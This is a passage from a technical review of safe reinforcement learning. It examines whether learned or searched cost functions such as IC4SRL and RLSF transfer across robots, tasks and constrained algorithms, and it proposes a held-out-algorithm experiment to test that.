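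Designers can easily make the same mistake with hand-written costs, such as a cost of 1 for each step on which the agent does not move away from a hazard, because the cost of a single step is easier to judge than the total over an episode.

Booth et al. recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a training setting for the algorithm. He et al. make the same separation when they distinguish extrinsic from intrinsic costs. This separation lets a designer retune the training signal for each algorithm and still compare all of them by one standard. A researcher who instead tunes a cost on one algorithm and then uses it to compare several gives the first algorithm an unfair advantage.

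### Reusing the search instead of the signal

Recent work on automated reward design has found that search methods also carry over unevenly. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes rewards, trains policies on them and revises the rewards based on the results. In one example that shows why training is necessary, a language model wrote eight rewards for a robot that had to press a button, and all eight passed automatic code checks. After training with PPO, the best reward led to success in 89% of attempts and the worst never did.

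The researchers tested 30 design choices, such as how to summarise feedback for the language model, by adding them to existing systems across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped. Most of the others, including many that the researchers had proposed themselves, had small or uncertain effects. A design choice that improves one system on the tasks it was designed for may therefore do little elsewhere.

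However, a simple combination of choices did carry over. The researchers tuned it by trying 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks. They then ran it on 21 tasks in four groups, along with a variant that used a different score to select rewards. The two versions ranked first and second overall, and they kept those places when the researchers excluded the tasks used for tuning.

In these experiments, the search method produces a new reward for each new task. This supports He and colleagues' fallback of rerunning AutoCost for a new algorithm or environment, but it offers no evidence that a designer could skip the second search and reuse the first cost.

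### Moving IC4SRL to new tasks and robots

IC4SRL is a cost function that He and colleagues found by searching on the Point robot's Goal task with hazards. They then kept it fixed and trained new policies in five other environments, using five seeds and a cost limit of zero. For comparison, they trained the same algorithms on the extrinsic cost alone.

| Environment | CPO with IC4SRL | PPO-Lagrangian with IC4SRL |
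|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal, hazards (used in the search) | Zero violation | Zero violation |
| Point, Goal, pillars | Zero violation | Zero violation |
| Point, Push, hazards | Zero violation | Zero violation |
| Point, Push, pillars | Zero violation | Zero violation |
| Car, Goal, hazards | Zero violation | Zero violation |
| Doggo, Goal, hazards | Violations remain, no meaningful reward | Zero violation |

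This is good evidence of transfer across environments. In the four Point environments, neither algorithm reached zero violation without IC4SRL. The change from hazards to pillars is especially informative because it also changed the extrinsic cost. The cost of a hazard grows with depth, while the cost of touching a pillar is exactly 1. IC4SRL helped with both, and He and colleagues did not retune the algorithms.

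The environments shared the features that IC4SRL needs. Its network takes only obstacle lidar as input, so it can process a pillar much as it does a hazard. The Car has the same obstacle sensors as the Point robot, but a camera-based robot would need a different network.

A transfer test can be uninformative if the algorithm learns too little. On the four-legged Doggo robot, CPO failed to earn meaningful reward even with the extrinsic cost alone. He and colleagues conclude that IC4SRL can help only if the algorithm can already learn something useful in the environment. The Doggo result therefore does not show that IC4SRL suits PPO-Lagrangian better than CPO, because no cost could be expected to help an algorithm that has not learned to walk.

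These experiments do not test whether the cost transfers to a new algorithm, because the search used both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, and He and colleagues selected IC4SRL because it worked with both. They say that other algorithms might need an even more conservative cost. An algorithm that gives up reward when its cost stays permanently above the limit could equally need a less conservative one.

### Moving learned costs between robots

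Chirra and colleagues tested transfer between robots for RLSF, which learns a cost from an evaluator's judgements of safe and unsafe behaviour. They learned a cost while training the Point robot, then froze that cost and used it to train the Doggo robot from scratch. For this, they left the robot's own speed and acceleration out of the cost's inputs and kept the sensors that detect goals, boundaries and obstacles. The table compares the transferred cost with the true cost. Its values are averages over three seeds, with standard errors where Chirra and colleagues report them as a range.

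| Doggo task | Measure | True cost | Transferred cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Return | 2.69 ± 0.24 | 2.00 ± 0.27 |
| Circle | Unsafe steps | 0.63% ± 0.09 | 0.18% ± 0.05 |
| Goal, limit of 40 | Return | 1.45 ± 0.06 | 1.20 ± 0.26 |
| Goal, limit of 40 | Cost | 40.86 ± 4.80 | 37.31 ± 6.77 |

Chirra and colleagues describe the two as comparable. The transferred cost kept Doggo at least as safe on average, but the return was 26% lower on Circle and 17% lower on Goal. With three seeds, the difference on Goal could easily be noise. On Circle, the lower return and the lower share of unsafe steps fit RLSF's known tendency to label some safe states as unsafe.

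Doggo's returns are also very low. On the Goal task, the Point robot earned about 25 with RLSF, compared with 1.20 for Doggo. A robot that makes so little progress gives little evidence about whether a cost guides it well around hazards. As with CPO in the AutoCost experiments, a stronger learner would make a better test.

This experiment changes the robot but not the algorithm, since it used PPO-Lagrangian to train both the Point robot and Doggo. Chirra and colleagues say that RLSF can work with any constrained algorithm that learns from its current policy's data. That is plausible, because RLSF is designed to recover the cost that defines safety, and a correct definition is the same for every algorithm. But a 0-or-1 cost gives little indication that the agent is approaching an unsafe state, so another algorithm could still learn poorly from it, even if the definition is correct.

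*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues explicitly for reusable constraint definitions, because constraints often belong to the environment, as traffic rules apply to every vehicle. Its experiments took a cost learned for a simulated four-legged ant and applied it, with ten seeds, to an ant with two disabled legs and to a point robot with a different reward. All the agents that received the cost trained with RCPO, the early Lagrangian method. The experiments compared ways of learning a cost, so they cannot show how a given cost would work with another type of constrained algorithm.

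None of the three sets of experiments therefore shows whether a frozen cost works on an algorithm it was not tuned on. They vary the robots, tasks and obstacles, but the algorithm that uses the frozen cost is either one from the search or the only one tested.

### How an average can hide a failure

Adding more algorithms to the search would help, but only if the score shows when one of them fails. Suppose a search trains policies with algorithms X and Y, and a designer later wants to use algorithm Z. The invented numbers below give the extrinsic cost per episode after training.

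| Candidate cost | X | Y | Average of X and Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

A search that ranks candidates by their average on X and Y chooses candidate 1, which is the worst for Z. Its perfect average doesn't show this because it leaves out Z. If the search included Z, the averages would be 0.30, 0.07 and 0.07, and candidate 1 would lose.

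With more algorithms, an average can hide a failure even when it includes the failing algorithm. Suppose candidate 1 has zero cost with nine algorithms and a cost of 0.9 with the tenth. Its average cost is 0.09, which is lower than that of a candidate with a cost of 0.1 with all ten. But a designer who plans to use the tenth algorithm would much prefer the other candidate.

The search could instead minimise the worst result:

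minimise over θ the largest extrinsic cost across the algorithms.

This would reject candidate 1 as long as the algorithm it fails with is included in the search. But if one algorithm cannot learn the task at all, as happened to CPO with Doggo, its high cost dominates every candidate's score, and the search cannot distinguish between them. Measuring each algorithm against the best result it achieves with a cost tuned for it alone would avoid this, because an algorithm that fails with every cost would then not count against any particular candidate.

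### A test with held-out algorithms

To test transfer directly, an experimenter could start with four algorithms that have different updates, such as CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and CRPO. The experimenter would run four searches for a cost, each leaving out a different algorithm, then freeze each cost and train with the algorithm left out. FOCOPS would be a weaker choice for the held-out algorithm if CPO took part in the search, because FOCOPS simplifies CPO's update and may share its weaknesses.

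The held-out algorithm needs at least three training conditions: the extrinsic cost alone, the extrinsic cost plus the frozen cost, and the extrinsic cost plus a cost searched for that algorithm. If F is the designer's score for the resulting policy, the share of the possible benefit that transfers is

T = (F_frozen − F_extrinsic) / (F_own − F_extrinsic).

For example, if the frozen cost scores 1.5, the extrinsic cost 0.5 and the algorithm's own cost 2.5, T is 0.5. A value near 1 would mean that a second search is hardly worth running, and a negative value would mean that the frozen cost does worse than the extrinsic cost. The ratio is meaningful only if the algorithm's own cost clearly outperforms the extrinsic cost. On the Hopper task, plain CPO already had no violations at a limit of zero, so there would be little benefit to transfer.

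Each condition should also have the same tuning budget, say 20 combinations of training settings. In CRAX, changing one PPO setting more than doubled the rewards of several algorithms on Point Push, so an untuned algorithm could fail for reasons unrelated to the cost. For Lagrangian methods, tuning should include the multiplier's starting value and learning rate.

The scale of the cost should be tested separately, because PPO-Lagrangian is sensitive to it. The experimenter could first test the frozen cost unchanged, and then multiply the combined cost by a constant chosen within the tuning budget and test it again. If only the rescaled version works, the shape of the cost has carried over but its scale has not. That would still be useful, because finding one number takes much less work than finding 41.

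The same test should include a hand-tuned safety margin. IC4SRL looks much like a margin when plotted by position, so a simple margin might carry over just as well. The margin's width would have to be tuned on the same algorithms used to search for the cost, and the held-out algorithm could not be used for either.

To support a claim of zero violations, the experimenter should test the final policies on many new layouts. If a policy completes 300 independent episodes without a violation, the experimenter can be 95% confident that its true violation rate is below about 1% of episodes. After only 30 such episodes, that upper bound is about 10%.

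The full design needs a lot of computation but is feasible. With seven generations of 50 candidates per search, four searches on three algorithms each would take 4,200 training runs, and four more searches on one algorithm each would add 1,400. At AutoCost's rate of 50 runs every 3.8 hours, the 5,600 runs would take about 18 days on its machine, not counting tuning and final evaluation. Simulators that run on graphics processors could shorten this considerably.
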